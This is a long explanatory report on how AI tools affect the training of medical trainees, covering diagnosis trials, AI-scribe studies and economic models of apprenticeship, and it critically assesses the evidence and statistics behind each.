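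The effect also varied by disease. The paper's lupus figures repeat the overall results, apparently by mistake, so the table uses lupus figures inferred from the totals.

| Correct diagnosis | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of blood vessels | 0% | 85% |
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 56% | 53% |
| Lupus | about 41% | about 94% |

These results don't measure learning, because students gave their final answers with ChatGPT's suggestions in front of them and took no test later. A student who copied the name of the rare blood-vessel disease got the same credit as one who had learned to recognise it. To tell them apart, the researchers would have had to test both groups on a new patient with that disease some weeks later, without ChatGPT.

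### Following wrong advice

The rheumatoid arthritis case described a 20-year-old woman with four months of symptoms. Before using ChatGPT, 25 of the 34 students in that group diagnosed her correctly. ChatGPT usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, which by definition starts before age 16. Afterwards, only 18 students were correct, and 13 chose the juvenile disease, up from one. Two students asked ChatGPT about the age limit and kept their correct answer.

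Roemer and colleagues report that students over-relied on the AI in 8 of the 29 instances when its top suggestion was wrong. That count probably leaves out students who switched from one wrong diagnosis to another, since 12 students switched to juvenile arthritis in this case alone. Students also rejected correct advice and ended up wrong in 8 of 73 instances.

Using ChatGPT also raised students' average confidence from 5.2 to 7.0. Before they used it, more confident students were more likely to be right. Afterwards, confidence was no longer linked to accuracy, so a supervisor could not have used it to decide which answers to check.

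Less experienced doctors seem more vulnerable to wrong advice. Ochsner's *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, a set of slides for hospital doctors who teach, describes a 2018 study by Bond and colleagues of 30 fellows and 9,000 readings of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Fellows tended to follow the computer's reading when it was wrong, and accuracy fell most among the less experienced.

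AI explanations don't necessarily protect trainees from the AI's mistakes. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which medical students made less accurate diagnoses with misleading AI explanations than with no explanation. An explanation can make a wrong diagnosis more convincing, especially to someone who doesn't know which findings are missing.

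This is compatible with the customer-support study, in which the weakest agents gained most from AI. People who know little have more to gain from correct advice but also less basis for rejecting wrong advice. The support agents' AI drew on the company's best agents and presumably gave useful suggestions most of the time. In the Marburg trial, ChatGPT was right in 67 of 68 attempts at the other two cases, and students benefited greatly.

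ChatGPT-4o is also far weaker than today's best models, which should give wrong advice less often. That would make trainees' assisted diagnoses safer, but it would give trainees less practice at noticing errors unless teachers deliberately introduced some.

### Tests after training with AI

*Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students* (Alkattan, Alreshaid and colleagues, 2026) tested students without the AI. The study enrolled 82 students at two Saudi dental schools, and 79 finished. The students looked for decay between teeth on X-rays and graded its depth on a six-step scale. They scored one point for each exact match, up to a maximum of 60.

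Four weeks after a first test, everyone had an hour of training with the same teacher and the same 20 X-rays. One group saw each X-ray beside a copy on which AI software had marked suspected decay in colour. The other group saw only the plain X-rays. The next day, both groups took a new test without AI.

| Average result | Trained with AI | Trained without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Score before training | 30.0 | 28.8 |
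| Score after training | 27.7 | 27.4 |
| Minutes taken before training | 17.2 | 19.8 |
| Minutes taken after training | 12.8 | 15.8 |

The groups scored almost the same after training, and the confidence interval allows for a difference of about five points either way. But neither group improved, so an hour's training apparently taught them too little for the study to show whether AI makes such training better or worse.

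Alkattan and colleagues conclude that AI training made students more efficient, because the AI group's answers were on average slightly closer to the correct depth. But the groups barely differed, with the average error rising after training by 0.09 steps on the depth scale in the AI group and by 0.12 in the other. The AI group also finished the last test significantly faster, but it was already faster before training, and both groups sped up by nearly the same amount, 4.4 and 4.0 minutes. When the experts writing the answer key disagreed about an X-ray, the researchers consulted the AI software. The experts made the final decisions, but consulting the software could have slightly favoured students who had trained with it.

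A small ultrasound study was more encouraging. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by Lyu and colleagues in which 12 radiology residents learned to grade breast lesions. After training, residents who had studied with computer-aided diagnosis software scored an average of 52 out of 100, compared with 54 for those taught face to face by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone.

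The software may therefore be a good substitute when no teacher is available. But the trial had only about four residents in each group, too few to show that the software matches an expert. Li and colleagues also don't say whether the software was off during the final test, so some of the gain could have come from its assistance rather than from learning. They also describe a larger trial in which residents at several hospitals learned to diagnose thyroid nodules (lumps) over 18 months. Both AI-assisted training and specialised training led to more accurate diagnoses than conventional training.

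Another thyroid study, *Improving the diagnostic performance of inexperienced readers for thyroid nodules*, measured learning and assistance separately. In it, 26 doctors with less than a year's experience judged 120 nodules, studied 3,000 images labelled benign or malignant, and judged the nodules again. Then they saw the AI's opinion and made a final decision. Their accuracy, measured by AUC (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of benign from malignant nodules), rose from 0.679 to 0.713 after studying, and to 0.758 with the AI.

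Less than half of the total improvement therefore came before the doctors had any help from the AI. A study that reported only the first and last figures would have combined the unaided gain with the gain from AI help. The unaided gain may also partly reflect familiarity, because the doctors had seen the same 120 nodules before. The 18 radiology residents clearly improved after studying, while the doctors from other departments did not. Perhaps the residents already knew enough about ultrasound to learn from labelled images alone.

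There are many wider studies, but the evidence is weak. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* (Lai, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 randomised trials with 4,911 students. The most studied use was a language model as a personal study aid, which raised scores on theoretical knowledge by 0.53 standard deviations across 12 trials with 955 students. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student with the AI would score higher than about 70 percent of those without it.

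Lai and colleagues rated the certainty of this result as very low, the bottom grade on a four-step scale. Most trials had a high risk of bias, and their results varied widely. No result in the review was rated above low. None of the trials measured whether students later behaved differently with patients or whether the patients did better.

Study aids also raised students' confidence by 0.91 standard deviations, more than they raised knowledge. The two averages come from different sets of trials, so they don't prove that AI makes students overconfident. Researchers could easily check for overconfidence by comparing each student's confidence with their score in the same trial.

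### How never-skilling might happen

A team at Duke-NUS Medical School in Singapore proposed three ways AI might hinder trainees' development: they fail to acquire competence, they don't learn when to trust the AI, and they become worse at monitoring their own thinking. The team's article appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, according to The Medical Republic's *The GP AI learning dilemma*. Team member Nan Liu and other educators discuss the problem in Cottingham (2026), *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education*, a report based on interviews.

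Trainees may fail to acquire competence because the AI supplies answers they would otherwise have to work out themselves. The clearest example so far is Shen and Tamkin's study of programmers, though they were learning a single software library, not a profession. The studies of medical trainees don't show this effect. The dental students did no worse after AI training, and the Polish colonoscopy trainees did better, but neither study is strong enough to rule out harm.

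There is much better evidence that trainees trust AI too much or too little. Some of the Marburg students trusted ChatGPT too much and abandoned a correct diagnosis, while others trusted it too little and rejected correct advice. But this happened within a single session, which doesn't show that months of AI use make trainees' trust less accurate. Trainees might get better at judging the AI as they see more of its mistakes.

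Weaker self-monitoring means trainees stop asking whether their own reasoning is sound. Tsim and colleagues cite studies in which people who relied more on AI caught fewer of its errors but stayed just as confident. But medical students were poor judges of their own performance even before chatbots. In a 2019 study that Tsim and colleagues also cite, at least 95 percent of 157 first-year students working with virtual patients overestimated how well they did. To show that AI weakens self-monitoring, researchers would need to follow similar trainees with and without it.

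The *Nature Medicine* account is therefore a reasonable set of hypotheses. Researchers have observed parts of it over short periods, but nobody has shown the whole sequence, in which trainees use AI for years and then can't diagnose without it. Laurah Turner, who oversees AI at the University of Cincinnati's medical college, told Cottingham that the research "hasn't actually been done yet."

*AI In Dental Education* places much of the responsibility for never-skilling on schools that let students advance based on work they did with AI. Schools could catch the problem before graduation by testing students every year on diagnosis without AI.

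### DEFT-AI on a hospital ward

In a 2025 article, Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin proposed DEFT-AI, a way for supervisors to respond when a trainee has used AI. The letters stand for diagnosis, evidence, feedback and teaching, followed by a recommendation about AI use. *Educational Strategies for Supervision of AI Use*, a summary on HealthManagement.org, explains what the supervisor asks at each step.

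Suppose a resident sees a patient like the 20-year-old in the Marburg trial and tells the supervisor that the patient has juvenile idiopathic arthritis. The supervisor first asks what diagnosis the resident had in mind before using AI, which tool they used and what they typed. The resident had suspected rheumatoid arthritis because the small joints of both hands were swollen and stiff in the mornings, but changed the diagnosis after a chatbot ranked juvenile arthritis first.

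The supervisor next asks what evidence there is for and against each diagnosis, and how the resident checked the chatbot's suggestion. The only evidence the resident can give is that the patient is young, and the resident admits to not checking. Together they look up the definition of the disease the chatbot suggested and find that it must start before age 16, but this patient's symptoms began at about 20.

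Before giving feedback, the supervisor asks the resident what went wrong. The resident realises that they gave up a diagnosis they could defend for one they couldn't. The supervisor agrees and adds that the resident's original reasoning was good and that one follow-up question about age would have exposed the error.

The supervisor then teaches the resident which blood tests help confirm rheumatoid arthritis. Next time, the supervisor recommends, the resident should decide on a diagnosis first and then give the chatbot a limited job, such as listing diseases the resident may have overlooked. Abdulnour and colleagues call someone who divides work this way a centaur, and recommend this approach for risky or uncertain tasks. They call someone who works with the AI throughout a task a cyborg, and consider that approach suitable for well-defined, low-risk work.

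For busy wards, Ochsner's slides shorten DEFT-AI to three questions and allow three minutes for them: what did the trainee ask the AI, how did they verify the answer, and how did it change their thinking? AAAAI's *Teaching Fellows About AI* (2026), a handout from an American society of allergy specialists, also recommends DEFT-AI. UCSF's *Diagnosis, Evidence, Feedback and Teaching (DEFT) AI* presents it as a way to prevent deskilling.

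Nobody appears to have published a test of whether DEFT-AI improves trainees' unaided diagnoses. DEFT-AI sensibly asks trainees to explain and check their reasoning, but the supervisor has to rely on the trainee's account of what they thought before using the AI. The supervisor also has to know enough to spot a weak answer, which may be harder for future supervisors who trained with AI themselves.

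The closest evidence is *ChatGPT-4o with faculty guidance outperforms AI-only and traditional learning in ultrasonography training* (Hong, Huang and Gao, 2026). For three weeks, 45 first-year residents in China studied ultrasonography for an hour a day. One group used textbooks and websites, another used ChatGPT-4o, and a third used ChatGPT-4o but spent one hour a week with a teacher who helped them evaluate and correct its answers.

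On a 150-question exam afterwards, the textbook group averaged 110.6, the ChatGPT group 119.9, and the group with both ChatGPT and a teacher 128.4. The differences on the 30 questions with images, which come closest to real diagnosis, were not statistically significant. No group had a teacher without ChatGPT, so the teacher might have helped just as much with ordinary textbooks.

The statistics are also unreliable. The paper gives two p-values for the total score, 0.02 and 0.000186, but its averages and standard deviations imply a value of about 0.05. The trial is a reason to test supervised AI use properly, ideally with a fourth group that has the teacher but no AI.

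### Advice before or after the trainee commits

Ochsner's slides recommend "commit-then-consult", a rule that trainees state their own diagnosis before they ask the AI. This is a good rule because a trainee who sees the AI's answer first may stop looking for alternatives, and Greengrass warns that early recommendations can encourage this. Committing first also makes the trainee recall and weigh possible diseases, which fits the generation effect, the finding that people tend to remember information better when they produce it themselves.

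The Marburg trial shows that writing down a diagnosis first doesn't stop people from following bad advice. Every student in the ChatGPT group had done so, and many still switched to the wrong diagnosis. But their first answers showed that nearly three-quarters had recognised rheumatoid arthritis unaided. Without those answers, about half the students would have seemed unable to recognise it.

Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's advice could also make trainees cling to a wrong one. That doesn't seem to have been a major problem in Marburg, where students rejected correct advice and ended up wrong only 11 percent of the time. But the ChatGPT group took longer, at about 8.4 minutes per completion compared with 4.8 for the others, partly because they answered everything twice. When a patient is deteriorating quickly, a supervisor can't reasonably make a trainee wait for useful advice.

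None of these trials randomly assigned trainees to see AI advice before or after committing to a diagnosis and then tested them without it, so the case for committing first rests mainly on general research on learning. The best order may also change with experience. Research on expertise reversal suggests that complete beginners could learn more from seeing a well-explained diagnosis first, because they don't yet know enough to make a sensible guess. Liu would still have students show that they can reason independently before they use AI as a clinical tool, and Ong and colleagues suggest that hospitals might restrict access until trainees have basic competence.

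Whichever order a trainee uses, the AI's answer is another opinion, so the trainee still needs to learn the outcome. A student who left the Marburg trial wrongly believing that the 20-year-old had juvenile arthritis, and was never corrected, might repeat the mistake with the next patient, which would be mis-skilling. Teachers could prevent this by using old cases with a confirmed diagnosis. Trainees would record their own answer, read the AI's advice, answer again and then learn what the patient really had. The medical school could also use their first answers to regularly measure how well they diagnose without AI.

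## Medical trainees and AI-written clinical notes

After examining a patient, a trainee normally writes a note covering what the patient reported, what the examination showed, what is probably wrong and what should happen next. An ambient AI scribe can instead record the conversation with the patient and draft a structured note for the trainee to check, edit and sign. Trainees who use scribes find their paperwork less demanding. Researchers know much less about whether these trainees still learn what writing notes used to teach.

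### What trainees learn by writing

Suppose a patient spends twenty minutes describing a sore knee, new breathlessness and a heart tablet she stopped taking last week. The trainee has to pick out what matters, put it in a sensible order and justify the suspected diagnosis.

For *Documentation as composing* (2022), Bowker, Torti and Goldszmidt watched 21 medical students and residents write clinical notes for more than 110 hours at two Ontario hospitals. One student realised while writing up her findings that she hadn't done a full neurological examination and would have to go back to the patient. A first-year resident copying a list of nine drugs stopped after the seventh, wondered aloud why the patient was taking one of them, and began reading an earlier note. Trainees who rushed their notes also seemed to get less teaching, because supervisors tended to tell them what to write instead of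 discussing the case.

Residents relied less on writing as they gained experience. One said he wrote out every note in full before dictating it at the start of his first year, but only 20 to 30 percent of them by the end of that year and 1 or 2 percent by his third. Senior trainees said they couldn't have reached their current level without first learning through writing.

Bowker and colleagues therefore advise against scribes for all but the most advanced trainees. Their evidence doesn't quite establish this, because they had no comparison group that didn't write notes. Some trainees also filled in each section without trying to make sense of it, so writing a note doesn't guarantee that the trainee has thought about the patient. But the missed examination and the puzzling drug show how writing can expose a gap while there is still time to fix it.

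Writing notes also lets teachers see a student's thinking, as Knych, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) point out in *When AI Scribes Join the Team*. A supervisor who reads an AI draft can't easily tell which parts of the reasoning are the student's own.

### Time and workload

The largest study of AI scribes, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, covers 8,581 clinicians at five American academic centres, 1,809 of whom adopted a scribe. It compares how adopters' and other clinicians' use of the electronic record changed over time. The table shows the estimated time savings for every eight hours of scheduled patient visits.

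| Minutes saved | All adopters | Residents |
|---|---|---|
| Total time in the electronic record | 13.4 | 113.9 |
| Time spent on documentation | 16.0 | 94.4 |

*From authoring to editing* (Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg, 2026) reports that residents saved nearly seven times as much time as adopters overall, but it compares the 94 minutes residents saved on documentation with the 13 minutes all adopters saved in total record time. For documentation alone, residents saved about six times as much.

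The residents' figures are much less certain than those for all adopters, because only 37 of the 670 residents adopted a scribe. Before adopting one, those 37 spent about 6.2 hours on documentation per eight scheduled hours, compared with 5.0 for the other residents. Afterwards, both groups spent about 4.9 hours. Some of the adopters might have caught up without a scribe as they gained experience.

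Residents who adopted a scribe had been seeing about nine clinic patients a week, or six scheduled hours if each visit took 40 minutes. At that volume, the scribe would save about 70 minutes of documentation a week, rather than an hour and a half every day.

In a smaller pilot at Yale, writing notes with an AI scribe felt easier to trainees but took no less time. Wright, Kanaparthy and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes on Trainee Documentation Burden*, gave 47 trainees access to a scribe for two months, and 43 used it. Scores on a workload questionnaire, where lower means less demanding, fell from 56.3 to 43.3. But the median time per note rose by 0.4 minutes, which could easily be chance (p = 0.568).

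Knych and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Doctors who type during a visit keep switching their attention between the patient and the screen, while those who write later have to remember everything. With a scribe, they don't have to choose between the two, and editing its draft may feel easier than writing a note, even if it takes as long. The pilot had no comparison group, though, so some of the improvement could come from enthusiasm for a new tool.

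Lower workload could be good or bad for learning, depending on whether the scribe removed typing or thinking. Neither study measured that.

### The Yale students' notes

Talwalkar, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe*, examined the notes themselves. In May 2025, all 104 first-year medical students at Yale interviewed and examined an actor playing a patient, then had 48 hours to write a note. At this stage they had no AI draft, but they could use any other resources.

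Forty-seven of these students volunteered to continue. Each received a draft that an AI scribe had made from the recording of their own visit, and had another 48 hours to revise their note. Trained fourth-year students scored both versions on ten parts, each from 0 to 100, without knowing which version they were reading.

Seeing the AI draft made little difference. The average score for the history of the illness went from 87.5 to 87.8. For the assessment, where students explain what they think is wrong, it went from 79.3 to 78.7. Average scores fell for nine of the ten parts, mostly by very little, and the overall average went from about 85 to 82.

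The largest change was in the chief complaint, the line that gives the patient's reason for coming, where the average score fell from 69.1 to 59.6 (p = 0.05). Scorers gave full marks only if this line included how long the symptom had lasted, as in "cough for three weeks", and just 8 of the 47 AI drafts included this. Some students probably replaced a complete line with the AI's shorter one.

The drop could also be due to chance. If the ten scores were independent and the draft had no effect, at least one would show a change this large about 40 percent of the time. But the missing durations are a specific reason to think the drop was real. More than half the students said the AI draft had left out important details, so they were not simply trusting it.

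### Regression to the mean

Of the 12 students whose first notes scored lowest, 9 improved after seeing the AI draft. Two-thirds of the students in the top quarter got worse. It looks as if AI helped weak writers and harmed strong ones. In customer support, AI did help the weakest agents most.

But regression to the mean could produce the same pattern even if the draft had no effect, as it could for the law students who revised their memos with Gemini. Here, chance might have affected the scores if the scorer overlooked a detail or was feeling strict.

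If all the students were equally good and only luck separated their scores, about 88 percent of the lowest quarter would improve on a second scoring and about 88 percent of the highest quarter would decline. The actual figures were 75 and 67 percent, so a moderate amount of luck could account for both. The best notes also had scores close to 100, which left them more room to fall than to rise.

Talwalkar and colleagues acknowledge both problems and recommend randomised trials that score students several times before they see any AI draft. Having some students revise their notes without a draft would also help. If the weakest of these students improved as often as the weakest students who saw a draft, the AI would probably not be the reason for the improvement.

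### Writing before seeing the draft

The Yale researchers made students write their own notes before seeing the AI's version, so the students had already decided which findings mattered and what might be wrong with the patient. This may be why their assessments hardly changed. Writing first can't be a complete safeguard, since many students in the Marburg trial wrote down a correct diagnosis and then abandoned it on ChatGPT's advice.

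No group in the Yale study started from the AI draft, so the study can't show how much it helped to write a note before seeing the draft, or what happens in clinics, where the draft usually comes first. A student who begins with a tidy, fluent note may never check what is missing from it.

The students also used the AI draft only once, and nobody tested whether they wrote their next note better or worse without one. About a fifth of them thought regular use might make it harder to learn to write a good note.

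### Four skills for working with a scribe

Raka and colleagues argue that medical schools teach students to write notes but not to check notes written by AI. They looked at public information from the 25 American medical schools with the most federal research funding and found none whose teaching about AI explicitly covered AI scribes. They propose teaching four skills, mostly through simulated visits.

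| Skill | Exercise | What teachers would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting errors | Correct an AI draft containing planted errors | Share of errors found and corrected |
| Reconciling the note with the visit | Fix a draft that has the facts right but the emphasis wrong, and explain the changes | Quality of the explanation and agreement with a reference note |
| Writing without AI | Write a full note unaided at regular intervals | Quality of these notes over time |
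| Calibrating trust | Decide whether to use, edit or reject drafts from easy and difficult visits | Agreement with experts, and confidence compared with errors found |

Some errors are easy to spot. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes an AI scribe that turned the drug pantoprazole into the Dutch word for plant care. Omissions are harder to spot because nothing on the page looks wrong. Raka and colleagues cite research in which omissions were the most common type of error. If the draft leaves out that the breathless patient stopped taking her heart tablet, the trainee has to remember that the patient mentioned it.

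Reconciling a note takes more medical knowledge. A draft could include everything this patient said but start with her sore knee and mention her breathlessness last. A trainee who doesn't know that new breathlessness is more urgent has no reason to reorder the draft. Raka and colleagues would therefore start teaching reconciliation only once students are working with patients.

Writing notes without AI preserves a skill that trainees will still need when an AI scribe fails or a patient refuses to be recorded. It also lets schools directly measure how well trainees perform unaided.

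To calibrate their trust in AI scribes, trainees need to know which visits require closer checking. In simulated visits in English and Spanish, AI scribes carried interpreters' mistakes into the notes, according to *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*. A trainee who speaks only English may remember the visit perfectly and still miss such a mistake, because the interpreter misled the trainee too.

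The four skills are sensible, but nobody has tested whether teaching them works. Exercises with planted errors may also make trainees look more careful than they are, because people who know they are looking for mistakes will read more closely than they would at the end of a shift. Teachers could measure this more realistically by occasionally planting an error in a simulated visit that trainees think is about something else.

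### Outcomes nobody has measured

According to Raka and colleagues, no study has measured whether the notes trainees sign are accurate, whether trainees catch the errors in AI drafts, or whether they still develop the reasoning skills that writing notes used to build. The quality of the drafts is also unclear. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a comparison in which AI notes were worse than clinicians' notes, especially in thoroughness and organisation. Raka and colleagues cite other comparisons in which AI notes were more thorough and better organised than doctors' notes, but less accurate.

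Researchers also don't know what trainees do with any time they save. In Rotenstein's study, adopting a scribe was associated with about 2.6 more visits a week for residents, who had about nine before. Seeing more patients is useful practice and might make up for some of what residents lose by writing less, but not if they rush the extra visits and approve the drafts without much thought.

*The Promise of Ambient AI Technology in Medical Education* (Shafazand, Bowers and Jayaraman, 2026) calls for controlled studies of note quality and clinical reasoning. A hospital could randomly give half its new residents an AI scribe for six months, then have all the new residents write up the same simulated patients without AI.

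### When to give trainees a scribe

In *Re-Centering Clinical Documentation in the Age of AI Scribes*, Chen, Leung and Bajra (2026) argue that trainees should use AI scribes only after they have shown they can write good notes independently. *Integrating AI Scribes into Medical Education* (2026), from a Johns Hopkins team, reaches a similar view after a six-month pilot in which 48 residents produced nearly 1,000 notes. Its seven guardrails include mastering note-writing first and editing every AI draft.

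The effect of such a rule depends on how schools define mastery. Yale's first-year students already scored well on a checklist that mainly measures structure, so by that standard many could start using a scribe almost immediately. In Ontario, some residents still relied on writing to think through complicated patients long after they had learned the format.

The main argument for early access is that students will encounter AI scribes at work anyway. Raka and colleagues compare this to the arrival of electronic records, when many American medical schools restricted students' access and new residents were poorly prepared. But learning to operate a scribe takes little time. In *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation* (Bracken, Whelehan and colleagues, 2026), ten first-year doctors in Ireland tried one on simulated ward rounds after a 10-minute demonstration and described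 it as easy to use. Checking a draft well is much harder, but students can practise that on sample notes while still writing their own.

Delaying AI use therefore seems right for students, who would lose little by waiting. It is harder to justify for residents, who have heavy workloads and more experience. Shafazand and colleagues suggest a compromise in which trainees write their own assessment and plan before reading any AI draft, and see some patients without AI. First-year residents would also compare their own notes with the AI's side by side. Shafazand and colleagues still recommend unaided notes as the default for students, even though one of their listed affiliations is Suki.AI, which sells AI scribes.

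Hospitals could also give scribes to supervisors. Knych and colleagues cite a study of an emergency department that assigned human scribes to attending physicians but not to residents. The residents reported more face-to-face teaching. An AI scribe might have the same effect, and the residents would still write their own notes.

Some notes probably matter less for learning. At the Irish hospital, first-year doctors write all the ward-round notes, often hours later, and one of them suggested that a single doctor could check the AI's versions while the others did more urgent work. Those others would then neither write nor check the notes. That may be a reasonable trade if the notes mostly record what senior surgeons have already decided, but a poor one for notes on a new patient whom the trainee has to diagnose.

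## Whether employers will still pay to train novices

A hospital that has residents write their own notes, or a law firm that has associates read contracts without AI, gives up time that software could have saved. The employer may never recover that time, because the novice can leave once trained. In the 1960s, the economist Gary Becker argued that a firm has little reason to pay for general training, which teaches skills useful at many employers, because a rival that spent nothing on training can offer the worker more.

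Suppose a bank spends $200,000 teaching an analyst skills that make the analyst worth $100,000 a year more to any bank. The first bank can recover its money only by paying the analyst less than the analyst is now worth, and a competitor can then offer more. So the analyst has to bear the cost of the training. Few beginners have $200,000, but they can cover the cost by accepting wages below the value of what they produce while they learn.

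This training bargain works only if beginners can do useful work. Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, argues on Silicon Continent that AI makes Becker's problem worse. Firms used to tolerate the risk of losing a trained junior because the junior had already earned them money. Without that income, a firm could train someone for five years and lose them to a competitor before recovering the cost.

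### Paying with routine work

*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models a senior who has knowledge to sell and a junior who has no money to buy it. The junior can't credibly promise to pay later, because nothing stops them from leaving once trained. The senior therefore teaches gradually and profits from the junior's work along the way. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo explains that the senior has a reason to prolong the training, since that income ends when the junior has nothing left to learn. A junior who could have learned the job in three years might therefore take ten.

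AI changes this exchange in two ways. First, it raises the floor, the skill level at which a junior becomes more useful than the software. A junior who can only do work below the floor has nothing to offer in return for teaching. In Rayo's words, "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing." On Silicon Continent, Garicano puts drafting a standard non-disclosure agreement below the floor and noticing a subtle security flaw in AI-written code above it.

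AI can also increase what a fully trained person can produce. A senior associate who uses AI well may handle more cases, so there is more worth learning. Advanced juniors also earn the firm more, and they have a better reason to stay until they finish training.

Garicano and Rayo combine the two effects in one number, the expertise leverage ratio:

Expertise leverage ratio = output of a fully trained graduate ÷ output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI

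If the graduate produces 100 and a novice has to produce 30 to outperform AI, the ratio is 3.3. Garicano and Rayo show that when the ratio is above Euler's number, e (about 2.72), careers are guaranteed to be viable, meaning at least as profitable as before AI. If AI improves until a novice has to produce 50 to outperform it, the ratio falls to 2 and viability is no longer guaranteed.

The definition of the ratio has changed slightly. An earlier abstract compared what the graduate produces with AI to what AI produces alone, as does Kellogg Insight. The two versions give about the same ratio if the novice produces only slightly more than the AI.

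### Why the threshold is 2.72

A simplified version of the problem shows where e comes from. In it, the senior keeps everything the junior produces during training, the junior can leave at any time and live on what they can already produce, and both discount future income at 10 percent a year.

A junior who can already produce 50 a year can either leave or stay, unpaid, until they can produce 100. At a 10 percent discount rate, staying is worthwhile for at most 6.9 years. A junior who can produce only 20 would stay for up to 16.1 years. A senior can therefore keep a junior longer by teaching less at the start.

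To keep the junior from leaving early, the senior has to teach just fast enough for the junior's output to grow by 10 percent a year. That is also the rate at which the senior discounts the future, so every year of training is worth the same to the senior in today's money. The senior's total gain is therefore simply the junior's starting output multiplied by the number of years:

- Starting at 20, training lasts 16.1 years and the senior gains 322.
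- Starting at 60, it lasts 5.1 years and the senior gains 306.
- Starting at 36.8, it lasts 10 years and the senior gains 368, the most possible.

The best starting point, 36.8, is the graduate's output of 100 divided by e. A different discount rate would change the length of the training but not the starting point. The senior can carry on as before unless AI can do work worth more than that, in which case the senior has to begin at a higher level, where there is less left to teach.

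The table applies this calculation to several cases. The figures follow from the simplified assumptions and don't describe any real profession.

| Graduate's output | Output needed to beat AI | Ratio | Years of training | Senior's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 3.3 | 10 | 368 |
| 100 | 50 | 2 | 6.9 | 347 |
| 100 | 80 | 1.25 | 2.2 | 179 |
| 120 | 50 | 2.4 | 8.8 | 438 |
| 150 | 50 | 3 | 10 | 552 |

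When the ratio falls from 3.3 to 2, the senior loses only about 6 percent of the gain, so the gain doesn't collapse when the ratio crosses the threshold. The loss is much larger when the ratio gets close to 1. If recruiting and teaching a junior cost the senior 200, training would still be worthwhile in the second row but not in the third, where the firm would stop hiring beginners.

The fourth row shows that a career can also become more profitable with a ratio below e, if AI raises the graduate's output enough. A ratio above e is therefore enough to keep a career safe, but it isn't required.

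A higher floor most hurts the people firms no longer hire. Juniors who still get hired may even benefit, because the senior has to teach them more at the start and finishes their training sooner. In a law firm example from Kellogg Insight, associates begin with more advanced work and bill more for it, but they finish training earlier and so earn the partners less in total.

An employer could in principle estimate the ratio for its own trainees, but nobody appears to have published one for a real profession. It would be hard to measure in work like auditing, where much of an expert's value comes from preventing problems. The floor also keeps rising, so a firm that hires a trainee today has to guess what AI will be able to do several years from now.

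### Who learns from whom

Garicano and Rayo model one senior and one junior. In the latest version of the paper on tacit knowledge, from June 2026, Ide models a whole economy to study which experts novices work for. People spend the first half of their careers as novices and the second half as experts. A novice picks up the tacit knowledge of the expert they work beside and later has exactly the same skill.

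Suppose 12 novices work for three partners whose skill is 100, 90 and 80, with four novices each. AI then takes over a quarter of the novices' work, so each partner needs only three. The other three novices go to a fourth partner with a skill of 60, who previously couldn't afford any. Everyone still has a job, and output rises at once because the machines are more productive and a fourth partner is now in business. But the average skill of the novices' mentors falls from 90 to 82.5, and the skill of the next generation of experts falls with it.

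Each partner has made a sensible decision. The three displaced novices would gain a great deal over their careers from working for a better partner, and they would gladly pay for the chance. But they have no savings, a bank won't lend against knowledge it can't inspect or repossess, and their wages can't fall below zero. The best partners therefore have no reason to consider the future earnings the novices lose.

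In Ide's model, the economy grows because the best experts each train several novices, who replace weaker experts in the next generation:

Growth factor per generation = (novices per active expert)^θ

The exponent θ is larger when the best experts are further ahead of the rest in skill. With Ide's value of 0.5, an economy in which each expert trains 2.25 novices grows by a factor of 1.5 per generation, or about 2 percent a year if a generation lasts 20 years. If AI reduces the number of novices per expert to 2, growth falls to about 1.7 percent a year. If each expert trained only one novice, skills would pass on unchanged and growth would stop.

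Automation can also increase the total number of novices hired, if it saves experts enough time to take on more projects. In the example, a partner who needs three novices per project instead of four would have to run at least a third more projects to train as many people as before. Ide thinks the evidence so far fits displacement better, perhaps because AI doesn't yet save experts much time or because their attention is limited. That judgment rests mainly on employment studies, which don't track where displaced juniors end up. Ide has only anecdotal reports that some graduates are going to smaller, less prestigious firms.

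### AI assistants for novices

In Ide's model, an AI assistant that helps novices with a task has a different effect from a machine that does the task for them. If the assistant only raises novices' output, the economy gets a one-time gain but its growth rate stays the same, because each expert still trains the same number of people. If the assistant also reduces the supervision novices need, experts can take on more of them and growth rises.

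An earlier version of the paper included AI assistants that gave every expert at least a certain level of skill. These assistants help people who never learned much, but novices who expect to rely on them later have less to gain from years of practice. For some starting conditions, introducing the assistant moved the model economy from steady growth to stagnation. Ide also noted that an assistant could instead speed up learning by letting novices draw on several experts at once. In the customer-support study, agents who had followed suggestions based on the best agents' chats stayed faster during AI outages, which suggests that this kind of learning happens.

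The latest version drops this model and leaves open whether AI will mainly help people work without expertise or help them gain it. The same tool could do either, depending on whether junior workers use it just to get answers or to understand them.

### How large the loss could be

The earlier version of the paper also estimated that the American economy would grow about 0.05 percentage points a year more slowly if AI automated 5 percent of novices' tasks, and about 0.35 points more slowly if it automated 30 percent. Over 40 years, the larger slowdown would leave output per person about 13 percent lower than otherwise. Ide described the exercise as neither a formal calibration nor a forecast, and no longer gives such an estimate.

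A more recent calculation uses other economists' projections of how much AI will raise output to find how many fewer novices experts would have to train for the gain to disappear after one generation. A projection by Daron Acemoglu implies a gain of 1.18 percent, which a 2.3 percent reduction in the number of novices trained would erase. A more optimistic projection by Aghion and Bunel implies a gain of 11.67 percent, which would take a reduction of about 20 percent to erase, as when a partner who used to train five juniors trains four.

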